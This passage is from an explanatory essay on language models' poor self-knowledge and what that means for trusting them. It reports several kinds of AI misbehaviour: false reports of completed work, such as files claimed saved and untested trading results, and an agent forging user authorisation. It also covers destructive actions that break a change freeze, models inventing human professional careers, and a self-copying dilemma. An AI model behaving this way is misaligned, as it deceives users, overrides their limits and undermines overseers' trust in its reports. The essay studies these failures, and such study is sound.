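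Eight of the nine evaluations measured how often a model gave in to a user who was wrong, chose a wrong answer because it earned more points, lied under pressure, used a forbidden tool, broke an airline's rules for a customer, transferred that customer to a human, let an applicant's demographic group influence a decision, or committed blackmail or more harmful acts in staged scenarios. The ninth measured only how often the model answered exam questions correctly.

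### How the test works

One evaluation measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A model answers 20 multiple-choice exam questions in each of 57 subjects, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is a *condition*, and its measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers separately ask the model to predict how often it would change its answer in 100 situations like this, which gives the predicted rate. They use 34 subjects to choose the wording of their questions and score the predictions on the other 23.

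The main score is the correlation, r, between predicted and measured rates, which shows whether the model predicts higher rates where it is more likely to abandon a correct answer. The second score, the signed bias, is the average of the predicted rate minus the measured rate, and it shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. A model can do perfectly on one score and poorly on the other. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in physics, 30% in history and 50% in law. If it predicts 0%, 20% and 40%, its correlation is a perfect +1 although every prediction is 10 points too low. If it predicts 50%, 30% and 10%, its bias is zero but its correlation is −1.

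Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. Because identical predictions cannot track differences between subjects, Blandfort and Pawar count this as a correlation of zero. When they showed Llama the exact questions, the correlation rose to +0.20. The average measured rate of the other models was a better predictor, at +0.37, and can be computed without asking Llama anything.

### How much there is to know

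A low correlation shows poor self-prediction only if the measured scores are not mostly noise. With 20 questions per subject, a model that actually gives way 30% of the time could easily score 20% or 40% by chance, so even perfect predictions would correlate with the scores at less than +1. The *noise ceiling*, c, is the highest correlation to expect from perfect predictions. Blandfort and Pawar estimated c by simulating repeated measurements, and excluded any combination of model and evaluation in which noise outweighed signal.

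Much of a model's behaviour is also common to all models. If every model struggles with the same subjects, a forecast for one of them needs no self-knowledge. Let r_pool be the correlation between one model's measured rates and the average rates of the others. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. Dividing r_pool by the ceiling first corrects for noise, and whatever the other models do not account for is the *self-specific share*:

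1 − (r_pool / c)²

For example, if r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, their ratio is 0.67 and its square is 0.44, so the self-specific share is about 0.56. Self-knowledge could then explain at most 56% of the reliable variation. This is an upper bound because some of that share may be impossible for a model to report.

The real shares ran from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A model's failure to predict its own exam results therefore means little, since the models mostly find the same subjects hard. The airline result is stronger evidence of poor self-prediction. The models had much more to predict about their own behaviour there, yet their self-reports correlated with it at only +0.01, or +0.11 when they saw how each case opened. These two figures are rough because only seven airline conditions entered the final scoring.

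### What the models' answers predicted

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting the measured rates, including several that never consult the model in question. These are the most informative ones, averaged over models and evaluations:

| Basis of the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
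| The model, shown its own measured rates on other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model, shown those same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items and asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact items and asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact items, each asked about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |
| The other models' average measured behaviour | +0.53 |

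Information improved the predictions of any model that had it, not just the model predicting its own behaviour. As an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. Taking the model out of the question altogether did not measurably worsen the predictions, as the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the range of chance.

Averaging cancels the errors of individual models, which may explain part of the +0.35, the result that looks most damaging. A cleaner test compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour. If the answers contained self-knowledge, they should best match the behaviour of the model that gave them. When models could see the exact items, their answers correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models.

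In the strictest comparison, which controlled for what the other models' behaviour predicts, item-informed self-predictions still showed a small partial correlation of +0.12, mostly on sycophancy and demographic bias. The researchers do not count this as proof of self-knowledge, because a careful reading of the items could produce the same result.

The study detected no advantage for larger models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were better than the smaller models' by 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to report on themselves somewhat better, but twelve entries are too few to rule out chance.

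### Flattering answers

Putting "you" in the question did consistently make the predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever the question said "you".

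The forbidden-tool evaluation puts an agent under growing pressure to take a prohibited shortcut. Every model in the pool denied that it would take it, in every condition. Among the models included in the scoring, these predictions were 42 points too low on average. GPT-5.5's denial was true, since it never used the tool in any of the ten test conditions. The scoring leaves out such cases because there is no variation to predict, so the averages don't reflect true denials. A customer comparing GPT-5.5 with Llama would have received the same assurance from both, but only GPT-5.5's was true.

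To test whether the models were hiding something they knew, the researchers used a survey technique for embarrassing topics, in which the respondent reports only how many items on a list apply and never admits to a particular one, but it revealed nothing. Using slang and adding a reassurance that models do this all the time got Llama 4 Maverick to stop denying the behaviour and brought its correlation to +0.47, but this approach failed on the other models. Describing the behaviour explicitly made the predictions worse. When the description of the points test stated plainly that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, the average rate that one Gemini model predicted for itself fell from 75% to zero.

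The rewording experiments suggest a more innocent explanation for many of the zeros. A model asked "Would you?" may answer with its policy, "I would not", but estimate a frequency when asked "How often would a typical AI assistant?" In 27% of paired items, a model gave exactly zero for itself and a higher figure for assistants in general, while the reverse happened in 3%.

However, the more flattering answer can be at least as accurate. On the points test, the self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while the answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, answers to the question about "you" were typically off by 25 points, and answers to the generic question by 27. Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the flattering bias but does not make individual estimates more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the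 two questions after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the analyses they had fixed in advance.

### Training a model on its own record

Teaching a model to predict what it will do is difficult because a network has no separate place to store facts about itself. The same weights produce its self-descriptions and its behaviour, so training that changes one can change the other.

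The developer records how often the original model, M₀, behaves in various ways and fine-tunes it to report those rates. The resulting model, M₁, is the one that will be deployed, but it has learned to describe M₀. The developer can then record M₁'s behaviour and train M₀ on the new record to produce M₂, and so on. The description is accurate only at a *fixed point*, a model whose record can be used to train M₀ into a model that behaves the same way. Repeated rounds are not guaranteed to reach one.

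Blandfort and Pawar gave four models one round of training in predicting their own answers. Each training example showed a few questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes", with the model's own measured rate as the correct answer. They then tested how well each model could predict its yes-bias, meaning how much more readily it endorses a behaviour when that requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". All four improved a great deal. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from −0.17 to +0.72. The training also shifted the bias itself, by 0.05 on average for a Gemma model and by 0.27 for Llama, so Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour before training.

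The gains were also narrow. On demographic bias, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22. But predictions made without querying Llama improved by 0.13, because the training had made its behaviour more typical, so only about 0.09 of the gain was specific to Llama's self-reports. The researchers also tried the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, which teaches a model to predict features of a single answer. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

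They offer a plausible hypothesis to explain this. When a model predicts its next answer, the computation that would produce it is already under way, and training only has to connect that computation to the report. A rate over thousands of situations is not present in any single computation, so training can at most teach the model to memorize a figure for each kind of question, and that figure would not carry over to other kinds.

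### How far the result reaches

None of the nine evaluations is clinical. All are public, so models may have been trained on text about them, but that should have made the predictions easier and so strengthens the negative result. The evaluations of agents, which act through a series of steps, have a more serious limitation. The model was given only the opening of each case, so it may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast, regardless of any self-knowledge.

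The researchers also could not tell whether a model had recognised a test. If a model behaved well because it noticed the conspicuous forbidden tool, its measured rate would be misleading, and comparing its self-report with that rate would reveal little about its behaviour in ordinary use. They could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting either. Of the thirteen outcomes they specified in advance, nine held as stated, one held in part and three failed. Among those three, the final test did not support the claim that models predict themselves slightly better on exam accuracy and misuse.

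### The distance between saying and doing

Some researchers find much closer agreement between models' words and deeds. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. This psychological theory predicts what people will do from their attitudes and intentions towards one specific act, such as turning over cards in a particular game. Broad traits like extraversion predict specific acts poorly even in people. Each model then did the tasks in question, under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and the researchers checked whether stronger stated intentions went with more of the behaviour:

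| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (adjusting stated confidence) | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Over the first three tasks, the correlation within the same conversation averaged +0.40, about what psychologists find in people. The broad traits predicted almost nothing. On implicit bias, however, models that declared a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

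The collapse on sycophancy is the important result for anyone who wants to use a questionnaire to predict behaviour. The models' stated intentions were fairly stable between conversations (+0.59), but their behaviour did not carry over at all (−0.02). When its questionnaire answers were still in the context, a model acted in line with them, so the questionnaire had been working as a weak instruction. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall once the researchers put the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate conversations. Giving the models a character to play made their self-reports steadier but did not make their behaviour match those reports. A doctor who questions the ward assistant in one window while it drafts summaries in another is also using separate conversations.

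Honesty is an exception, and what models say can still predict what they do when the two are tested separately. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared five frontier models' stated preferences with their advice. They asked each model which of two possible donation recipients it preferred, for every pair among 72, and asked in separate queries which of the two a user should give money to. The two resulting rankings had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused to advise more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

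These correlations are very large, but the two questions are almost the same. The link nearly vanished when Slama and colleagues used a less similar task, telling the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a given recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no reliable difference. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one. Blandfort and Pawar also object that work of this kind lacks a baseline from other models. If most assistants favour the same charities, one model's preferences would predict another's advice.

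Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the distant case more thoroughly. They first ranked each of seven models' preferences, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that the winning entry would fund an outcome the model ranked either high or low. Blinded judges picked the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is chance. The models were able to write better, since the work they produced when simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, but the researchers had chosen causes that any model would be trained to oppose, so this effect is weak evidence about individual preferences.

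Results from economic games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and found that these preferences implied different final-round results from those the models reached. The difference was most consistent for the models' own payoff.

### Questionnaires and agents

The questionnaires could still be at fault, since psychologists wrote most of them for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers were highly consistent and fell into five stable groups. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on the five corresponding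 qualities.

Models' self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average. Unreliable ratings do not explain this, because the human scores agreed reasonably well with those of a panel of AI judges (0.51). A hospital would care most about caution, which human raters scored more consistently than any of the other four qualities. Yet the models' descriptions of their own caution correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but readers rated it slightly more guarded than average. The highest correlation was for wordiness, at 0.40, although with only 25 models even that could be chance. Self-reported wordiness also did not predict how many words the models wrote.

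Contreras compares models with one another, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* compares situations within one model. A buyer who chose between products by questionnaire would need models to know how they differ from one another, and Contreras found little such self-knowledge. His study also shows that checking self-reports with another AI can mislead. On a group of items about being adaptable and engaging, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones.

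Models' answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the same study, direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who compared ways of asking across 24 models, argue that forcing a choice between two options mixes genuine preferences with effects of the format. Some of the measured gap between what models say they will do and what they do may therefore come from how researchers ask. A deployer still has to choose a way of asking and cannot know which one gives the true answer.

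*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) takes the objection further. A safety questionnaire typically describes a dilemma in a paragraph and offers a few options. An agent built on the same model works through a *scaffold*, software that feeds it information, keeps a memory and carries out its commands. In the paper's example, the questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. The agent would get lunch plans, fire-safety documents and office chat, with the news of the replacement in one cheerful email. Nobody would point out the dilemma or list the options, and any harm might come from a series of steps that each look innocent.

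Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's best evidence is that models which refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For instance, tools and scaffolds make a model more capable, but this does not show that it acts against its stated values. They call the matter an open empirical question, and sensibly place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to infer an agent's conduct from a model's answer to a paragraph-length dilemma.

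### Why the retrained models did better

These results are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues, whose risk-seeking models correctly described an unstated habit, mainly because the tests require different things. Training had pushed those models hard in one direction, and a model could pass just by leaning towards "bold" or "cautious". In the sycophancy test, a model must say whether it gives way more often in law than in chemistry. A model could correctly describe itself as bold and still be unable to say where its boldness shows. The same applies to the harmful models of Vaugrante and colleagues, whose self-ratings mostly reflected a large change that training had just made.

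Ordinary tendencies have no such push behind them. How often a model gives in on legal questions depends on many details of the questions and of its training, and no part of that training rewarded it for tracking how often it does so. But it has read a lot of text about how AI assistants behave. It can answer from that text, and Blandfort and Pawar's results strongly suggest that models do.

A study of models' internals complicates this account. Wang and colleagues had found that one steering vector could produce both risky choices and a risk-loving self-description. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to build such vectors for four small open models. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests but changed their behaviour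 in none. Vectors made from the models' own choices in a task changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-description. Instructions to take risks in a particular task seemed to change both, but only about a third of their effect on behaviour remained once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a general pull towards larger numbers.

Researchers could also add two vectors together so that a model reported caution while taking more risks. In these models, what a model says about risk is separate enough from how it acts that researchers can change one without the other.

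The most likely reason for the conflict with Wang and colleagues is that the two groups obtained their vectors differently. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues mostly extracted theirs by comparing activations in two situations, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs on hundreds of consistent choices. Training may produce a vector that changes both how a model behaves and how it describes its behaviour. If so, the accurate self-reports of retrained models are partly a by-product of how researchers created the habit, and there is no reason to expect accurate self-reports about habits that arose in other ways. This explanation remains a conjecture, since the two groups also used different models and tasks.

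Researchers could usefully test a case between the two extremes by training in a habit whose strength varies from one kind of situation to another. They could then score the model's predictions as Blandfort and Pawar did, asking the same question about AI agents in general as a control. Betley and colleagues got poor reports from models with hidden triggers, which suggests that these predictions would also be poor. Blandfort and Pawar instead propose checking whether an open model's activations contain information about its own rates of behaviour while it answers. If they do, better training might enable the model to report those rates, but otherwise researchers could learn them only by counting how often the behaviour occurs.

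## The argument that poor self-knowledge undermines trust

Poor self-knowledge does not by itself make a model untrustworthy. A hospital that never asks its ward assistant about itself loses nothing when the answers are bad. To get from the evidence about self-reports to a conclusion about trust, the argument needs several more steps:

1. In a critical domain, the deployer has to rely on the model in situations that nobody has tested.
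2. Only evidence about how this particular model behaves in those situations can warrant that reliance.
3. With human professionals, part of that evidence is their own account of their limits, habits and mistakes.
4. Current models' accounts of themselves are weak evidence about the particular model, and they lean favourable.
5. Other kinds of evidence do not fully replace them.

If all this is true, trust based on a model's self-description is unwarranted, and trust in models overall is weaker than it could be. Every step in the argument is open to a serious objection, and some steps need rewriting.

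### Situations nobody tested

A deployer could use a system only for the cases it has tested. The ward assistant's contract already excludes newborns, and the hospital could also exclude every other group it hasn't tested the assistant on.

This helps, and a cautious hospital should do it. But no two patient records are the same, so every draft is an untested situation in some respect. For the tests to apply, a new record must resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the assistant, and nobody has a list of those. The hospital can exclude cases only by features that somebody thought of. It may have tested the assistant on records of hundreds of patients with penicillin allergies without including one whose allergy appears only in a note of a daughter's phone call.

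The problem grows with the model's freedom to act. *Strangers to Themselves* points out that evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that the gap is widest for long tasks involving tools and several people, because tests of these tasks are expensive to build and their results are hard to measure. A hospital is much more likely to test what matters in a tool that drafts text for a doctor to sign than in an agent that also orders drugs and messages patients.

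The demand for evidence about *this particular model* is too strict as it stands. People buy a new car on the record of others like it, and in Blandfort and Pawar's tests the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than anything the model said. Such evidence is useful only as far as the models behave alike. The other models' average correlated at +0.89 with how readily a model chose wrong answers for points, but at −0.09 with how often it broke the airline's rules. Although the airline figure rests on very few conditions, a hospital with its own rules would be unwise to assume that its assistant follows them because other models do.

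### Machines that say nothing about themselves

Doctors prescribe drugs because of clinical trials, and passengers board aircraft because engineers have tested them. Drugs and aircraft have no self-knowledge, yet most of us think that trust in them is well founded. So a lack of self-knowledge can't be enough to undermine trust.

That is correct, and it refutes any version of the argument on which a system *must* know itself to deserve trust. But people can trust drugs and aircraft without self-knowledge partly because these have features that language models lack. Two tablets from one batch contain the same compound, whereas one model can behave differently under each hospital's instructions. A vendor can also update a model overnight, while a manufacturer can't change a tablet after delivery. An aircraft's crew can check whether it is within its speed and weight limits, but hospital staff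 have no instrument that shows when a patient's record is outside the ward assistant's limits.

Drug regulators also keep collecting evidence after trials end. Under Britain's Yellow Card scheme, patients can report reactions to a medicine that is already on sale. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, compare this scheme with their own collection of social media reports about misbehaving AI systems. No single report is fully reliable in either case, but many reports together can reveal a problem. The example of drugs therefore supports trusting a system that lacks self-knowledge only if someone keeps collecting evidence after its release.

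An aircraft's fuel gauge is a self-report in one sense. Pilots rely on it because engineers have checked such gauges against known quantities of fuel, and nobody needs to settle whether a gauge has self-knowledge. A language model's self-reports could earn trust in the same way if comparisons showed that they matched the model's behaviour in the setting where people will use them. Most comparisons so far have found a poor match.

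### What a professional's own account adds

Suppose a temporary doctor arrives on a ward and mentions that she hasn't put in a chest drain for three years and would like someone to watch. The hospital has no record of her doing one, so her remark gives staff the missing information without any effort on their part, before anything has gone wrong. The argument is that models don't provide this kind of evidence.

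People are not very good at explaining their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments and proposed that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes. Subjects sometimes did not know that a stimulus had influenced them, or even that they had responded at all. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in this situation work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than looking inward.

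This looks a lot like what models seem to do when they answer from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. If doctors do the same and hospitals still trust them, it seems unfair to distrust a model for it.

Other psychologists disputed the 1977 conclusion, complaining that it left "mental processes" undefined, and a reanalysis of one of the underlying studies found clear evidence that its subjects did have access to them. But even if the conclusion is right, it concerns the *causes* of what people do. The doctor with the chest drains is remembering roughly how many she has done and when, and she could be right about that without knowing why she finds them difficult.

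A language model normally has no such memory, so it cannot draw on yesterday's patients today unless the surrounding software supplies their cases. The most important human advantage here may therefore be memory rather than introspection. A deployer can make up for some of this difference by keeping logs. The model need not be the one to interpret them, since an outside analyst made better use of a model's record than the model did.

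A more radical objection is that even trust between people depends little on self-reports and mainly on licensing, supervision and liability. Hospitals, for example, don't let surgeons operate on the basis of a self-assessment. Zholia Alemi falsely told her patients that she was a psychiatrist. More conversation with her probably wouldn't have protected them, but a proper check of her qualifications would have.

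This is mostly right, but those institutions also rely on self-reports. A supervisor can't watch every procedure and depends on trainees to ask for help. A hospital learns of many near misses only because the person involved mentions them. The institution also gives people reasons to be honest, because a doctor who conceals a serious error can lose her licence. A model has no licence to lose and pays no damages. Its developer and deployer can be sued, which may lead them to test it more carefully, but that threat does not make the model's next statement about itself more accurate.

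The comparison with professionals therefore shows only that a self-report is useful inside a system of checks and penalties, not that hospitals trust doctors because doctors know themselves well. With an AI model, most of those checks and penalties would have to apply to its developer and deployer.

### How poor the reports are

The best counterexamples to the claim that self-reports are weak evidence are retrained models. For example, models retrained to seek risk accurately described themselves as bold. But such self-reports may not be accurate about habits that nobody deliberately trained into the models, and they were unreliable after a repair.

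There is much less evidence of self-knowledge in models without special training. Binder and colleagues checked whether these models' predictions about themselves matched their own behaviour better than another model's. For most models the match was not notably better, but Llama 70B and GPT-4o were exceptions.

Some of the weakness in models' self-reports comes from the way people ask. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that when models chose which of two situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour, their answers correlated at +0.22 with their actual behaviour, well above the result for direct questions about frequency. A forced choice leaves no room for a flat denial. Deployers who question a model should probably use this method, though the answers may still describe AI assistants in general.

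For ordinary models, self-reports are therefore weak evidence about the particular model, but they do contain some information.

### Whether testing can take their place

If the hospital can run its assistant on a thousand allergic patients and count the misses, it does not need to ask the assistant how reliable it is. This objection succeeds completely for any situation that somebody can reproduce, because counting the misses gives better evidence than asking.

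Behavioural testing doesn't cover situations that nobody has reproduced, and the obvious alternative is to test similar ones. *Strangers to Themselves* tried this by generating new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, measuring how the model behaved in them, and using the results to predict its behaviour in the real evaluation. This required the most resources of all the paper's methods, yet its predictions had an average correlation of only +0.14 with the model's actual behaviour. Showing the scenario generator the real test questions did not help (+0.11). The method did well on one evaluation, the staged scenarios about blackmail and similar harm, where the correlation was +0.56.

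A deployer therefore can't assume that a test resembling the job will predict how a system behaves on the job. Direct questions to the system were even worse predictors. Other evidence does not fully replace good self-reports, but good self-reports don't yet exist, so deployers haven't lost a source of evidence they once had.

Accurate self-knowledge in an AI assistant would be useful even to a hospital that took nothing on trust. If the assistant could accurately report that it tends to miss allergies recorded under old brand names, the hospital could check this within a day by writing fifty fictitious records that use such names. The testers would need the report only to decide what to test. Without it, they can test only for failures they have thought of or already seen.

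### From useless reports to harmful ones

So far the argument supports only the claim that self-reports add little, in which case a sensible deployer could ignore them. A more serious objection is that fluent false reports do harm because people act on them. A case supports this objection only if the report is false, someone acts on it, and that person ends up worse off than if the model had given no report.

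#### Invented careers

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested whether models mention that they are AI when asked about their expertise. The study covered sixteen open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each model held 50 conversations under each of six system prompts. One prompt was empty, one described a helpful AI assistant, and four gave the model a human career, such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centres. Diep asked the same four questions in every conversation, starting with "How did you acquire your knowledge?", and collected 19,200 answers.

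| Standing instructions | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Across the four careers, models acknowledged being an AI 36.2% of the time on average, and every model did so less often than under neutral instructions. In the neurosurgeon role, models acknowledged it in only 3.8% of first answers. One claimed to have completed medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge being an AI more often, and the averages for individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%.

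The remaining 63.8% of answers did not acknowledge being an AI, but not all of them were lies, since an answer can leave that out without saying anything false. A language model classified the answers, though its labels matched Diep's own on 168 of 177. Diep also used only one wording for each career, so the gap between adviser and neurosurgeon may come from the phrasing rather than the profession.

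The audit is evidence that a deployer's instructions can override even the easiest fact a model can report about itself. It is weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge, because the same models acknowledged being AI almost every time under neutral instructions. One could say that they were doing as they were told when they invented a residency. But a patient who types a question into a clinic's website doesn't see the deployer's instructions, so the invented residency gives her a false reason to believe the advice.

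The deployer can therefore also change the rate through its instructions. In a separate run, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered it to 12.4%. Results also varied widely between models, and the sentence about true nature raised one model's rate by 89.5 percentage points but lowered another's by 8. A hospital would have to test the sentence on its own model, with the rest of its instructions in place.

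Diep's audit shows that false or misleading self-reports are easy to produce, but not that they cause harm. Harm would require people to act on those reports, and the audit measured only answers, not what readers believed or did. An earlier experiment that the paper cites found that an authoritative conversational style increased users' trust, and that warning them about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it. It seems likely that an invented surgical career would have a similar effect, but the experiment tested style rather than false biography, and measured trust rather than reliance.

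#### The database that could be restored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

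Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database that the agent then told him a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He later told Fortune that if it happened again he would challenge the agent's answer instead of relying on it. The press accounts of this exchange depend on Lemkin's own posts and do not establish whether the agent made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options.

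The report was false, and by his own account Lemkin relied on it for a time. It is less clear how much harm the report did. The deletion caused the loss, and the false report could have made it permanent, but because Lemkin checked, the report seems to have caused little more than a delay and a day or two of distress.

Models usually give flattering answers when asked to predict their own misconduct. This agent, however, was describing misconduct that had already happened, and it said the damage was worse than it was. It also said that it had "panicked", an explanation that sounds human and that nobody can check. If the bias changes direction once something has gone wrong, deployers can't correct for it by treating every self-report as slightly too favourable.

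#### Files that were never saved

A more recent case supports this argument better. Among the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected between October 2025 and March 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved a user's files to disk when they existed only in its context. The user explicitly asked it to verify this twice, and both times it confirmed that the files were saved. The files were lost when the software later shortened the context to make room, as it does in long sessions.

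The false report caused the loss, rather than worsening an earlier accident. The user doubted the agent and would presumably have saved the files another way if it had said no or not answered.

In a similar incident from the collection, a system reported win rates and profits for a trading strategy it had never run on the user's data. In another, an agent wrote itself a message authorising it to publish a website, published the site, and then claimed the message had come from the user. Most of the deceptions the researchers found involved work the system had only pretended to do.

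The evidence is thin, since it consists of posts on the social network X, most of which nobody investigated. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the posts, although on a sample of 52 its scores agreed with the human reviewers' consensus (0.77) at least as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other (0.70). The search narrowed 3.4 million posts, selected for signs of trouble, to 698 incidents, 516 of which received the lowest qualifying score. Such a collection can prove that something happens, but not how often. Most of the harm was minor or reversible.

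Many well-known accidents don't involve a false self-report. In April 2026 an agent from the company Cursor took about nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent readily admitted what it had done. The backups looked lost because the hosting company's interface no longer showed them, not because the agent said they were gone, and the company restored the data. Later that year Claude deleted a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Claude also admitted its mistake and that the professor recovered the files through Dropbox. In both cases the harm came from what the agent did,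 and a better self-description afterwards would have made no difference.

The case of the unsaved files is different because the user was being careful. Careful people check, and when a system can talk, the quickest way to check is to ask it. A false answer can then keep them from finding an error they would otherwise have caught. A system that can't talk can also mislead people, as the PocketOS backups show, but it can't reassure someone who has begun to have doubts.

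The same thing could happen in a hospital. A doctor who is unsure about a drug list might ask the assistant whether it checked the list against the recorded allergies, read that it had, and sign off on it. But none of the cases above took place in a hospital. Trials in which physicians receive AI advice are better evidence of how doctors behave than accounts of programmers.

### What survives

A slightly narrower version of the first conclusion holds, namely that trust based on a model's *unchecked* description of itself is unwarranted. Trust is warranted only if it varies with how trustworthy the system is. Trust based on denials could not do this in the forbidden-tool test, because true and false denials looked alike. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about human professionals or the limits of testing. The conclusion would no longer apply if somebody had checked such reports against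 behaviour in the relevant setting, as engineers check a fuel gauge.

The second conclusion, that trust overall is weaker than it could be, holds only in the sense that accurate self-reports would strengthen it. They would help most in situations that testers failed to imagine, though nobody knows how much. Even without them, a hospital with good tests, narrow uses and working supervision can have warranted trust in a model with no self-knowledge.

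The argument that poor self-knowledge causes harm is strongest where a model reports on work it has just done. The remedy there doesn't require self-knowledge, because ordinary software can record whether a file is on the disk or whether the assistant opened the allergy list. The hospital can show the doctor that record next to the draft, so she doesn't have to ask the assistant.

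## Stated confidence and stated reasons for a single answer

A log can show that the assistant opened the allergy list, but not that it recommended the right drug. A doctor considering a single recommendation wants to know how likely it is to be right and why the assistant made it. Stated confidence and stated reasons are separate kinds of transparency, and a model can be good at only one of them. For example, it might be right nine times out of ten when it states 90% confidence, yet give reasons that did not influence its answers.

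### The arithmetic of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is a property of many answers together. One wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show that the confidence was too high.

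Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is 20 points too high. It gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right, a gap of 5 points. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = (100/200) × 20 + (100/200) × 5 = 12.5 points

Researchers usually sort the answers into ten or fifteen groups by confidence, and the result depends somewhat on where they draw the boundaries.

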